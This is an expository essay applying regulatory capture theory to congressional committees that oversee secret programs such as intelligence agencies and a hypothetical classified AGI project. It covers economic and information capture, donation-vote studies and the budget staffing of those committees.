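# Capture theory and the oversight of secret government programs

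## What is capture, and who could capture a committee that oversees a secret program?

Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the people it oversees instead of the public. Political scientists and economists first developed the idea to explain government agencies that regulate private business, such as the federal commission that set railroad rates in the United States, but it also applies to legislatures. A few small committees in the US Congress oversee secret programs, including nuclear weapons in the early Cold War and, since then, spy satellites and covert operations. Their members see information that reporters, voters and most other legislators cannot. A classified government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would probably come before similar committees. Such a committee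 might hold the program to account, or it might promote and defend it. It could do the latter because it has been captured, or simply because its members think the program is a good one.

### How the idea developed

*The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington 1952) was one of the first full statements of the idea. The ICC was the Interstate Commerce Commission, and marasmus is a medical word for wasting away. Congress created the Commission in 1887 under pressure from farmers and commercial shippers whom the railroads had overcharged, and for about thirty years those groups supported it while the railroads opposed it. After the First World War, shippers lost interest because the Commission had stopped the worst abuses. Farmers lost political influence as people moved to the cities, and the railroads had decided that they could accept regulation. Huntington argued that an agency needs more political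 support than opposition to keep its powers and budget, and the Commission now found that support in railroad management. By the 1940s barge lines and coastal shippers were complaining bitterly of its bias. When two federal maritime agencies asked the Commission in March 1946 to investigate the rates at which railroads competed with ships, the Commission took nine months to begin.

Capture as Huntington describes it can happen without bribery. The Commission drifted toward the one group that still cared a great deal about what it did. This mechanism applies fairly well to secret programs, because few people outside such a program know enough about it to care.

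In 1955 Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, generalized the pattern into a "life cycle" of regulatory commissions, running from gestation and youth through a devitalized maturity to old age. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, objects that this makes decline sound like a natural process, with no attacker. In his view, capture implies that the firms have made war on the agency and won. He also doesn't count regulation as capture if the legislature meant it from the start to serve the firms. By that definition, if legislators set up a committee partly to promote a program, the committee's enthusiasm is no evidence of capture.

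The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries acquire regulation from politicians and that it mainly benefits those industries. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article and made little effort to distinguish legislators from bureaucrats. This is less of a problem for a study of committees because, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Stigler's own cases, state limits on truck weights and the licensing of occupations, were mostly laws that legislatures had passed.

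Stigler described economic capture, which works through money, votes, jobs or local spending. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 led several writers to other explanations, which *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) collects. Information capture works through the overseer's dependence on information from the body it oversees, or through the volume and complexity of that information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the second form in 2010. Cultural capture works through shared identity, deference to status and personal relationships. The economist Willem Buiter used the term "cognitive regulatory capture" for a possible result, in which officials absorb the aims and the view of reality of those they are meant to regulate.

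In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom criticizes both material and non-material theories of capture. He finds little solid evidence for the material kind, since scattered interests often do well in politics and concentrated ones sometimes lose badly. The non-material kind, he argues, starts to look like the ordinary marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others don't. This second objection is serious for secret programs, because legislators convinced by a classified briefing may be on the way to capture or may have learned something.

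### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition of capture because people were using the word so loosely. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly turns the regulation, as written or as applied, away from the public interest and toward its own. They allow "interest" to replace "industry", and they say that the definition covers legislatures as well as agencies. In oversight, capture means that the supervised interest deliberately and repeatedly turns the supervising body away from serving the public and toward serving that interest.

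Anyone who alleges capture must show three things. The first is what the public interest was, stated specifically enough that an opponent could prove them wrong. The second is that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the special interest. The third is that the special interest set out to cause that move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Motive alone is not enough, and neither is benefit, because an industry can gain from a policy by accident or because a policy that serves the public also serves the industry.

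This is a strict standard. Carpenter and Moss say the American case that comes closest to meeting it is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct airline regulator, and even there they find proof of the airlines' intent and action elusive. They accept that they may miss some real cases because they think over-diagnosis is currently the more common error. They also apply the standard to cultural capture, although its victims may not notice it.

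Kwak shows how hard it is just to establish what was in the public interest. Even after a financial crash, it is hard to prove that the deregulation before it was against the public interest as people could have known it at the time, because a sensible gamble can lose and reasonable people disagreed about the policies. Secrecy makes this harder. If a committee backs a surveillance system for ten years and it then emerges that the system caught nobody, critics have to show what the committee should have concluded from documents they cannot read, and the system's defenders can always reply that the rest of the file would support a different conclusion.

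Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but does not eliminate it, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. The degree depends on how well the public fares, whatever the overseer's motives, so a committee that wanted only to please an agency could still be only weakly captured if it stopped some waste.

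A committee would be strongly captured only if it were worse than no committee at all, and the remedy would be a different committee rather than the repairs that weak capture calls for. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He explained that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss warn against treating the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the Commission, since it records only what one interested observer expected. But it does describe what strong capture of a committee might look like. A committee that examines very little, but allows officials to assure critics that Congress has looked into the matter, could leave the public worse off than an open absence of oversight.

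### An elected overseer and a public program

People suspected legislators of serving private interests long before they suspected agencies. Novak (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argues that Americans created the administrative state largely to prevent, or at least get around, undue influence within legislatures. Engstrom asks why Iowans tend to end up on agriculture committees; when he wrote, both of the state's senators and two of its representatives sat on them. He adds that political scientists dispute whether committee members differ much from the typical legislator. Still, the theory does not exclude elected bodies, and Kwak says his ideas could apply to government actors other than agencies.

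An intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory fits awkwardly into the role of the regulated company. A railroad is a private firm with owners to pay, whereas an agency or laboratory has a public purpose, so its interests overlap far more with the public's. Those interests still conflict over particular matters, such as the size of the budget, the survival of a project that isn't working, freedom from inquiry, and the concealment of mistakes. An agency would have captured its committee if the committee repeatedly took its side on such matters because the agency had worked to bring that about. The signs could be actions, such as approving money that the program did not need, or omissions, such as not ordering an inspection. Carpenter and Moss call capture "corrosive" when it weakens regulation by omission, and they think that most recent complaints about capture concern this kind.

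Anyone who alleges that a committee has been captured has to name the captor, because the agency is only one possibility. The agency's contractors want their orders to continue. Federal law bars them from giving money directly to candidates for Congress, but their political action committees and executives can give it, while an agency has no political action committee. The president and senior appointees want freedom of action and may want a quiet committee. These interests can conflict. If a president tries to cancel a satellite that both the agency and the manufacturer want to keep, a committee that saves it has resisted the president but may have been captured by the manufacturer.

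Co-optation also resembles capture from the outside. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied it in the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region of the South. *Missing in Action* (2015), a reappraisal of his work, stresses his concern with how interest groups deflect organizations from their goals. The Authority gave the region's agricultural colleges, and through them the main farmers' organization, a large share in running its farm program. This won it local acceptance, but the new partners then bent its farm and land policies toward their own preferences. A secret program co-opts a legislator when its managers bring him in early, so that he shares responsibility for the program and can hardly denounce it later. This may lead to capture, but the legislator may also change the program, as the outsiders changed the Authority.

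Deference means that the committee goes along with the experts because it thinks they know best, without anyone having tried to influence its members. Neglect means that the committee does not look. Party loyalty leads members to shield an agency while their own party holds the White House and to attack it when the other party does. The evidence can separate some of these. Members acting from party loyalty should switch sides when the White House changes parties, but members captured by the agency should not. Neglect produces few hearings and few questions, whereas a member who champions the agency can be very active.

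In practice, observers do not distinguish capture from neglect. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report, describes the subcommittees that nominally oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) before the mid-1970s. Many people thought these subcommittees were too close to the agencies to be objective, and some described the attitude of the responsible committees as "benign neglect". Both criticisms may have been true, but the two problems need different remedies. More staff and more meetings would help a neglectful committee but could make a captured one worse, by bringing its members into more frequent contact with the program's managers.

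### What the overseers can see

American officials may read classified material only if they have a clearance and a need to know that material for their work. A clearance is a formal finding that the government can trust someone with information at a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). Within those levels the government creates compartments, mainly for intelligence sources and methods, each with its own list of people allowed in. A special access program has stricter controls than its classification level would normally bring. For the most sensitive of these programs in the Department of Defense, the secretary may restrict certain reports to the chair and the senior minority member of each congressional defense committee. Members of Congress have access by virtue of their office and do not go through clearance investigations, but their staff do. A program's cleared overseers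 are the legislators and staff who may see its secrets, and some programs have only a handful of them.

The best-known groups of cleared overseers are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. Congress established them in 1976 and 1977, after investigations led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike into abuses by the intelligence agencies. Each year they write the bill that authorizes intelligence programs, and the Senate committee also examines the president's nominees for senior civilian intelligence posts. The law requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", which includes telling them about significant plans, illegal activities and serious failures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committees for appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs, the judiciary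 and homeland security also share jurisdiction over parts of intelligence.

### The argument to be tested

The case for expecting secret programs to win over their overseers has four steps:

1. Secrecy removes rival interests and outside information.
2. Overseers come to depend on the program for what they know, and to identify with the people who run it.
3. National-security framing, which presents the program as the answer to a grave foreign threat, raises the price of dissent, because delay or criticism then appears to help an adversary.
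4. Therefore the overseers promote the program more than overseers of an open program would.

Huntington could document the ICC's bias because barge lines, truckers, other government departments and the courts had publicly quarreled with it. The Supreme Court upheld the Commission in about 93 percent of cases between 1936 and 1940, and in 74 percent between 1946 and 1950. A secret program produces no such public quarrels. Congress also relies heavily on what political scientists call fire-alarm oversight, in which a committee waits for outsiders to complain, rather than police-patrol oversight, in which it looks for problems itself. Outsiders cannot complain about a program they don't know exists. Engstrom worries more about capture as decisions become smaller and harder to see. His example, which involved no classified information, is how the Department of Justice decides whether to join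 private lawsuits over fraud against the government. Until he assembled a large set of data on those cases, even the department's overseers in Congress had no general view of its role.

The claim is that secrecy makes a committee more favorable to a program than it would be if the program were public. An intelligence committee's praise for its agencies is weak evidence of this, because many committees like the programs they oversee. The agriculture committees, for example, support farmers in full public view. A better test would compare a secret weapon with an open one of similar cost and purpose, or one program before and after its disclosure. Comparing a spy agency with a highway department would confuse the effect of secrecy with the effect of defense as a subject. Even if committees do favor secret programs more, capture is only one possible explanation, and anyone who offers it still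 has to show that the program's people, its contractors or the executive set out to produce the difference.

Secrecy may make a committee either more or less likely to champion the program it oversees. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear program from 1946 to 1977, worked under heavy secrecy and had a reputation for championing the program. But secrecy also removes some of the rewards for doing so, because a legislator cannot take credit with voters for a satellite they don't know exists.

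## What could a legislator gain by serving a secret program?

Economic capture works on legislators because they need votes and money to be re-elected. A secret program can win them few votes, but its contractors can still give them money, and the taxpayers who pay for it are unlikely to complain.

### Votes and money in exchange for favors

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as something an industry buys from a political party. The industry supplies votes and resources, including campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler suggested that one reason so many politicians are lawyers is that a company can legally send business to a congressman's law firm, but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. In return, the industry may get a subsidy, protection from new competitors, limits on rival products or fixed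 prices. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroads.

Stigler argued that if a legislator denies ten large industries their subsidies, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging. The people whose money he saved will hardly notice, because each had too little at stake to find out about it. Stigler said oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, and he thought voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote.

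Much of this reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained in 1965 why small groups with a concentrated interest organize better than large groups whose interest is spread thin. Suppose a needless contract brings one company $100 million in profit and costs 150 million taxpayers $1 billion. The company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Each taxpayer loses less than seven dollars, and would save that money even if other people defeated the contract without his help. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that such a public can't reward the politicians who help it or punish those who hurt it.

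Stigler's evidence was mixed. His figures on truck weights fitted the theory well, but in his study of occupational licensing more than half of the relationships were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, corrected the theory on a point that matters for secret programs. In Stigler's version one group outbids the others and wins. Peltzman's politician wants the largest possible majority, M, and has to count the losers as well:

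M = n × f − (N − n) × h

In this model, people who benefit from a policy are more likely to support the politician as their benefit rises, and everyone else is more likely to oppose him as their cost rises. Each extra dollar he transfers to the beneficiaries increases both support and opposition, and he stops when the next dollar would lose him more support than it gained. At that point, an industry that benefits would still like more. He may also favor some consumers at the expense of some producers, so no single interest gets everything.

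Secrecy weakens h, the opposition of the losers, because people can't vote against a program over its cost or a danger it creates if they don't know that it exists. If h did not respond to cost at all, Peltzman's politician would keep raising the tax until a higher rate brought in no more revenue. Real secret programs don't go that far, since they compete with one another for money and some officials and legislators can see the total. But the losers' opposition, which Peltzman thought limited all regulation, limits secret programs much less.

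Secrecy also lowers f, the probability that a beneficiary supports the legislator, because most of the voters who benefit don't know it either. The beneficiaries who do know are mainly the program's managers and contractors, who cast few votes but may have money. In Peltzman's simplified model, money is useful to a politician only for reducing opposition, so the managers and contractors of an unopposed program would have no reason to give him any. That is probably too strict, because a legislator can spend a satellite maker's donation on answering an opponent who attacks him over farm prices.

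### An overseer who can hide what he finds

Economists later worked out when an overseer would conceal evidence in return for a reward. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) describes three levels: a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which relies on the agency for information. Laffont and Tirole note that "agency" could also mean a regulatory agency together with the members of its oversight committee, with the rest of the legislature replacing Congress. For a secret program, the three levels are the program and its contractors, the committee, and the public.

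The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, but Congress does not. If Congress pays enough to keep a high-cost firm going, a low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the costs are low. It can show Congress the proof, and the firm then loses its extra profit, or it can claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof. In a secret program, the hidden fact might instead be that a system doesn't work or that a laboratory is unsafe.

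Let S be the program's stake, meaning what it would lose if the supervisor reported the evidence. Let s1 be the supervisor's income after reporting and s0 its income after claiming to have found nothing. A favor worth one dollar to the supervisor costs the program 1 + λ dollars. The extra cost, λ, covers the risk of prosecution, the supervisor's reluctance to betray the public, and the waste involved in paying with dinners or jobs instead of cash. The program will spend at most S on silence, so the supervisor can receive at most S / (1 + λ). By staying silent it gives up s1 − s0. Honest reporting therefore pays when

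s1 − s0 ≥ S / (1 + λ)

Laffont and Tirole think outright bribes are uncommon. They list several other ways a firm can influence an agency: later employment with the firm, friendships, a promise not to criticize the agency in public, and help for elected officials who have influence over the agency. This help includes campaign contributions, as well as votes and lobbying by the firm's employees and by people in towns where it has plants.

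Congress can restore honesty by paying more for evidence or by reducing the stake, and in the model it does both. It reduces the stake by moving the firm's contract closer to one that refunds whatever the firm spends, so that the firm profits less from hidden savings and has less reason to conceal them. But the firm then makes less effort to save money. The possibility of bribery has made the policy worse even though no one pays a bribe. Finding no improper payments around a secret program therefore doesn't show that the danger of capture did no harm.

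In the model, a group can pay the supervisor only to hide information, so it has power only when it gains from Congress's ignorance. Consumers who want more output at a lower price have no such power, because they benefit when Congress learns the truth. A program's managers gain from Congress's ignorance whenever the evidence concerns a failure.

### An example with invented numbers

Laffont and Tirole do not include a separate chance that someone else uncovers the truth. The example below adds one because secrecy affects it. Let q be the chance that a reporter, a rival or an inspector finds evidence that a legislator has hidden. Let P be the penalty he suffers if that happens, and let R be his reward for reporting the evidence, which replaces s1 − s0.

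Two things change. The program will pay less for silence that may not last, so its largest worthwhile outlay falls from S to (1 − q) × S. The legislator who hides evidence must also expect to lose q × P. He does better by reporting when

R + q × P ≥ (1 − q) × S / (1 + λ)

If q is zero, this becomes Laffont and Tirole's condition again. Suppose S is 100 and P is 60, in arbitrary units. All the numbers in the table are invented.

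| Case | q | λ | R | Gain from honesty | Largest favor | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open program | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 25 | Report |
| Secret program, favors cost the same | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 45 | Hide |
| Secret program, favors cost less | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 26 | 60 | Hide |
| Secret program, favors cost more | 0.1 | 4 | 20 | 26 | 18 | Report |
| Secret program, favors cost more and honesty earns less | 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 18 | Hide |

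In the open program, the legislator gains 20 from reporting and avoids an expected penalty of 30, while the best favor on offer is worth 25. When the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the expected penalty falls to 6 and the value of the favor rises to 45. In this example, secrecy makes dishonesty more rewarding than honesty, even though no one has become greedier.

The result depends on λ, and secrecy could push λ in either direction. Secrecy lowers the legal risk because fewer people can notice a suspicious favor, but it may also make it harder for a contractor to show that it rewards people who help it. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) finds that a firm may prefer promising a regulator a lucrative later job to paying a hidden bribe, because the job is public and proves to other regulators that the firm keeps its promises. When the decision behind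 the job is classified, most outsiders can't tell what the firm was rewarding. With the numbers above, secrecy stops favoring concealment once λ passes about 2.5, which is when the program must spend about $3.50 to deliver a dollar's worth of benefit.

Secrecy probably also reduces R. A senator who exposes waste in a highway program can hold a press conference, but one who finds it in a classified program may get credit only from a few colleagues. The last row of the table shows that this reduction can cancel the protection costly favors provide.

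### Few votes in secret work

The example assumes that the legislator has found evidence. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the chance of finding it depends on the supervisor's budget for investigation, but legislators also decide how much of their own time to spend looking. Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that they have little reason to spend it on intelligence. A legislator who doesn't look has no evidence to hide in exchange for a benefit.

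Zegart interviewed more than eighty current and former officials, legislators and congressional staff. She argues that elections give legislators little reason to work on intelligence. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told her that "no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee. American voters care more about domestic policy than foreign policy, and intelligence gets even less attention than the rest of foreign policy. Of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy. Farmers cluster in states such as Iowa, where they give their legislators information and reward them for using it, but no state depends on intelligence in that way. Contractors can lobby openly for a $28 billion fighter plane but must lobby for a secret satellite behind closed doors, and legislators whose districts build the satellite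 can't say much about it.

Zegart counted the hearings that fifteen House and Senate committees held in five separate years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including classified ones, compared with 77 for Energy and Commerce and 104 for Foreign Affairs. Powerful legislators also seem to have lost interest. In 1987, 73 percent of Senate Intelligence Committee members held top leadership posts in the chamber, and by 2007 only 33 percent did.

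Both chambers limited how long members could serve on these committees, though the Senate dropped its limit in 2005. Many people say Congress meant the limits to keep the agencies from co-opting their overseers. Zegart doubts this because Congress never set such limits for the armed services committees, which presumably face the same danger. She thinks the limits survive because they let members move on to committees that do more for their constituents.

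On this account, secrecy should produce neglect more often than enthusiasm. The figures partly support that, but a count of hearings measures how active a committee is, not whose side it takes. Zegart's account also describes the average member, and some legislators still have a reason to join, such as one with a satellite factory in his district or one who wants to look presidential on national security. If his colleagues take little interest, such a member may have more influence than he would on a committee that everyone cares about.

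One of Zegart's cases shows how hard it is to predict which legislators will protect a secret program. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected on the Senate floor to a classified satellite program. *The New York Times* reported that the program's cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellites could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. The Intelligence Committee, which specializes in secret programs, had voted twice to end this one, with support from both parties. The appropriations committees, which control the money and have a much wider range of duties, had overruled that committee and kept the program going.

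Zegart puts most of the blame on overwork. The Senate subcommittee that funded both defense and intelligence had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion. According to Senator Kit Bond, it usually went through the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes. Agencies that had lost an argument in the intelligence committees could appeal to these busy legislators, who found it easiest to agree. But Zegart also cites the political scientist E. Scott Adler, who found that in half of the appropriations subcommittees, members tended to come from districts that stood to gain unusually large amounts from the bills they wrote. The satellite may have survived because of neglect, local spending or both. To show economic capture, a critic would have to find out which appropriators defended the satellite and what its builders had given them or their districts.

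*Communication Policy Reform, Interest Groups, and Legislative Capture* argues that agencies are generally eager to please the committees that oversee and fund them. The important bargain, it argues, is the one in which committee members, especially chairs, offer regulated companies access to policy negotiations in return for campaign money. For a secret program, this would make the contractor more likely than the agency to capture the committee.

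### Whether closed doors keep lobbyists out

Some writers believe that secrecy protects legislators from this kind of bargain, because a lobbyist who pays for a secret vote cannot check that he got it. D'Angelo and Ranalli (2019), in *The Dark Side of Sunlight*, blame much of the growth of lobbying in Washington on reforms that Congress adopted in 1970, which led to more recorded votes and open committee meetings. Before those reforms, the political scientist Lester Milbrath wrote that a lobbyist considering bribery had "no assurance that the bribed officials will stay bought".

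D'Angelo and Ranalli give several examples. In 1969 members of Congress approved many special tax breaks in open session, and then a committee of both chambers removed them in private. In the tax reform of 1986, committee chairs shut lobbyists out of the room, and Congress abolished loopholes worth $60 billion a year. In 2018 the Florida Senate passed a two-year ban on the sale of certain rifles by a voice vote, which does not record individual positions. When the senators had to repeat the vote by roll call, the ban failed.

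D'Angelo and Ranalli also report that the number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to 2,445 in 1982. They accept that new business regulations and changes in campaign finance law may have contributed, so the timing alone proves little. Kirkland and Harden's *The Illusion of Accountability* offers some support from the states, linking open legislatures to a larger system of organized interests. Voters in the more open states were more satisfied but less informed, according to Notre Dame News' *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry*. If so, the public may scrutinize the open program in the example above less than its invented 50 percent chance of detection implies.

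The economist Andrea Prat gives a theoretical version of the case for closed doors in *The wrong kind of transparency* (2002, published in final form in 2005). He distinguishes between seeing what an expert does and seeing what comes of it. Seeing the action can do harm, because an expert who wants to look able may ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able expert to do. A legislator who has good private reasons to doubt a popular weapon might therefore vote for it in public and against it in a closed room.

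Brookings' *Why Critics of Transparency Are Wrong* (2016) answers that private meetings often fail too. The congressional "Super Committee" on the deficit worked in secret and still failed to reach a deal because its members disagreed about taxes. This is a fair reply to people who expect secrecy to produce compromise, but it doesn't address the claim that lobbyists need to see the votes they pay for.

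A stronger objection is that the interested party in a secret program is usually in the room. Closed doors kept the lobbyists out in 1986, but in a classified hearing the agency's officials answer the questions, so they know which members are friendly. They also see the resulting budget, and a contractor soon learns whether its own project has survived. Voters, the press and companies without clearances remain outside. Laffont and Tirole mention a count of 820 committees in 1979 on which government and the defense industry met, most of them behind closed doors. This kind of secrecy hides favors from the public but not from those who might pay for them. It may still conceal how each member voted, in which case a contractor would have to rely on gossip or the agency.

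Prat's distinction weakens the comparison further. He argues that a public that can see the consequences of a decision might do better not to see the decision itself, but for most secret programs the public sees neither.

### What contractors' donations can prove

Campaign donations to members of Congress are public even when the programs are secret, so researchers can compare donations with votes. The best-known comparison concerns a House vote in July 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Representative Justin Amash proposed an amendment to cut off money for such collection, and the House rejected it 217 to 205. MapLight, a nonprofit that studies money in politics, totaled what each representative received from defense companies' employees and political action committees in 2011 and 2012. According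 to National Law Review's *House Members Voting to Continue National Security Agency's (NSA) Dragnet Surveillance*, members who voted to continue the surveillance had received an average of $41,635, which was 122 percent more than the $18,765 average for those who voted to end it.

A few large recipients don't explain the gap. Howard McKeon, who voted to continue the program, had received $526,600, more than any other member of the House. Without him, the average for the 217 members who voted that way would fall only to about $39,400. Reason's *Congressional Surveillance Supporters Get Big Defense Bucks* adds that defense money predicted the vote better than party did. That comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because party predicted the vote badly. Most Democrats supported an amendment by a conservative Republican, and most Republicans opposed it.

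Members' opinions are a serious rival explanation, since contractors may give to legislators who already agree with them. LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* analyzed the vote statistically without using donations. It found that liberals were more likely to support the amendment, as were members at both ends of the political range, while moderates opposed it. Members' votes years earlier on the original Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, also mattered after accounting for ideology and party. Of those who had backed the Act, 65 percent voted against Amash. A proper test would have to check whether donations still made a difference after accounting for all these factors.

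Even then the test would fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires proof that the interest acted to change the policy. The Nation's *Lawmakers Protecting NSA Surveillance Are Awash In Defense Contractor Cash* acknowledged that nobody knew whether the companies involved had tried to influence the vote. The donations came from the whole defense industry, including companies that may have had no stake in phone records. MapLight's averages cover the entire House, without separate figures for the intelligence committee. The program was also no longer secret by the time of the vote, so the case provides little evidence of how legislators behave when a program is secret.

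A later vote showed a similar gap in defense money, but this time the side that had received more per member lost heavily. In June 2014 the House voted to stop funding "back doors" in software and warrantless searches of Americans' communications. MapLight reported in *As House Passes NSA Restrictions, Lawmakers Backed by Defense Industry Log Votes* (2014) that the 123 members who opposed these limits had received an average of $75,400 from the defense industry over three years, compared with $35,500 for those who supported them.

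The pattern also appears where secrecy is not the issue. In September 2021 the House rejected a 10 percent cut to the Pentagon's budget by 332 votes to 86. *Dems Who Opposed Pentagon Cuts Received Nearly 4x More Donations* (National Priorities Project, 2021) describes an analysis of the Democrats alone, which removes party as an explanation. Those who opposed the cut had received an average of $60,680 from military contractors and their employees since January 2019, compared with $16,497 for those who supported it. The gap is wider than in either surveillance vote, though the figures cover different legislators and periods. If contractors donate to friendly legislators whether the spending is open or secret, the donations are not evidence that secrecy makes economic capture worse.

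A better test would follow the same legislators before, during and after their time on the House intelligence committee. The House limits how long members can serve on it, so many leave at a time they did not choose. If contractors are paying for influence over secret programs, their donations to a member should rise when he joins and fall when the limit forces him out, compared with donations to similar members who never served on the committee.

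## What happens when the program is its overseers' main source of information?

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the supervisor sometimes finds proof that a firm's costs are low, and the firm tries to buy the supervisor's silence. The overseers of a secret program, however, usually get their evidence from the program itself. Its managers can keep a bad report from legislators, so they don't need to buy anyone's silence. A committee can therefore end up serving a program even if none of its members has taken money or wants to do the program a favor.

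### Too much information, or too little

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, developed the idea of information capture by looking at how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, a process that is almost entirely public. The law requires the agency to consider everything anyone sends it about a proposed rule, and nothing limits how much a company may send or makes the company pay for the staff time spent reading it. Courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs and keep needless evidence away from juries. Wagner calls the lack of such limits "filter failure".

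Companies respond with letters, meetings, technical comments and petitions to reconsider. Environmental groups with small budgets can't afford to keep up, and they struggle to raise money for a fight over details that donors don't understand, so they drop out. The agency's staff then face one well-funded party, which can also sue them. Wagner thinks that even officials who believed in the agency's mission may be relieved to let the industry write the rule, because that lets them finish sooner.

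Wagner argues that information capture, unlike economic capture, works even on officials determined to resist, and that it can happen when the dominant party isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so an accidental flood of paper wouldn't count, although the public might lose just as much.

In a secret program, the law excludes rival groups from the start, so cost isn't what keeps them out. The managers can also send overseers too much information, too little, or both at once. Wagner mentions secrecy as one of the things that make information costly for other people, but she is mainly concerned with excess. Suppose the managers deliver two thousand pages on a satellite's sensor and leave out the one memo reporting that the sensor fails in the cold. Staff won't learn of the failure even if they read every page, and if they stop halfway,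 they won't know whether the memo was in the rest.

Part of Wagner's mechanism doesn't apply to Congress. The EPA has to consider every comment, and companies can take it to court, but no law requires a senator to read a budget document. A committee can send back a two-thousand-page document and ask for ten pages, though to do that well it needs staff who know which ten to ask for.

### A dozen budget staff

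Mary Sturtevant, a former CIA analyst, reviewed the CIA's budget for the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence: One Perspective* (1992), she estimated that the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers had about a dozen full-time budget staff in total. They reviewed programs that cost billions of dollars and employed tens of thousands of people.

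Because the programs were secret, Sturtevant wrote, the staff were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". They had no other sources on budget requests, since few people with lawful access to a program wanted to bring information to the committees. They could normally review a program only once a year, through a briefing, a budget book and written questions and answers. The staff made up their minds quickly. Senators had to read classified papers in the committee's rooms, or in their own offices with a security officer present. Many got hurried oral briefings instead and took no notes. As a result, the staff wrote most of the detailed recommendations on which the senators voted.

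The agencies also presented their budgets in a way that drew attention to new projects. Continuing programs, the great majority, went unexamined, although the staff kept asking for more information about them. A program that no longer worked might therefore be safe once it had survived its first few years.

Members of the House Intelligence Committee wrote in their fiscal year 2027 intelligence bill that the budget documents they receive leave out a "significant" amount of money, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). They added that only one part of the intelligence community has ever passed a financial audit cleanly, although the law has required annual audited statements since 2014. An agency fails to get a clean audit when its auditors can't fully vouch for its accounts, which doesn't necessarily mean it wasted anything.

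Despite her complaints, Sturtevant believed the committee did its job effectively. Its staff could see the budgets of all the agencies, while most managers knew only their own. A former budget director had advised her to look at the "seams" between budgets, where two agencies duplicate each other's work or both overlook something. For example, at least four military services, four national intelligence organizations and several law enforcement agencies had programs for reconnaissance aircraft or their sensors. The staff liked to ask a manager whether he knew of a similar program at another agency, and often he didn't. They were also free to criticize the president's budget, which agency officials had to defend.

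Comparing agencies gives a committee information that no single program controls and is a good way to find duplication. It works less well for a program that has no counterpart, because the staff have nothing to compare it with. Sturtevant was also judging her own work. Oleszek (2004) notes in *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function* that twelve years later, the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 called Congress's oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional".

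### Alarms that outsiders cannot raise

A small staff might be enough if other people did most of the watching. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress usually works this way, relying more on "fire alarms" than on "police patrols". In a fire-alarm system, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and organized groups inspect an agency's decisions, challenge them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

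McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators had good reason to prefer fire alarms. A committee on patrol spends much of its time on decisions that have bothered nobody. A complaint comes from someone who has already done most of the work of finding the problem and will be grateful for help. A committee that holds few hearings may therefore be overseeing an agency quite efficiently.

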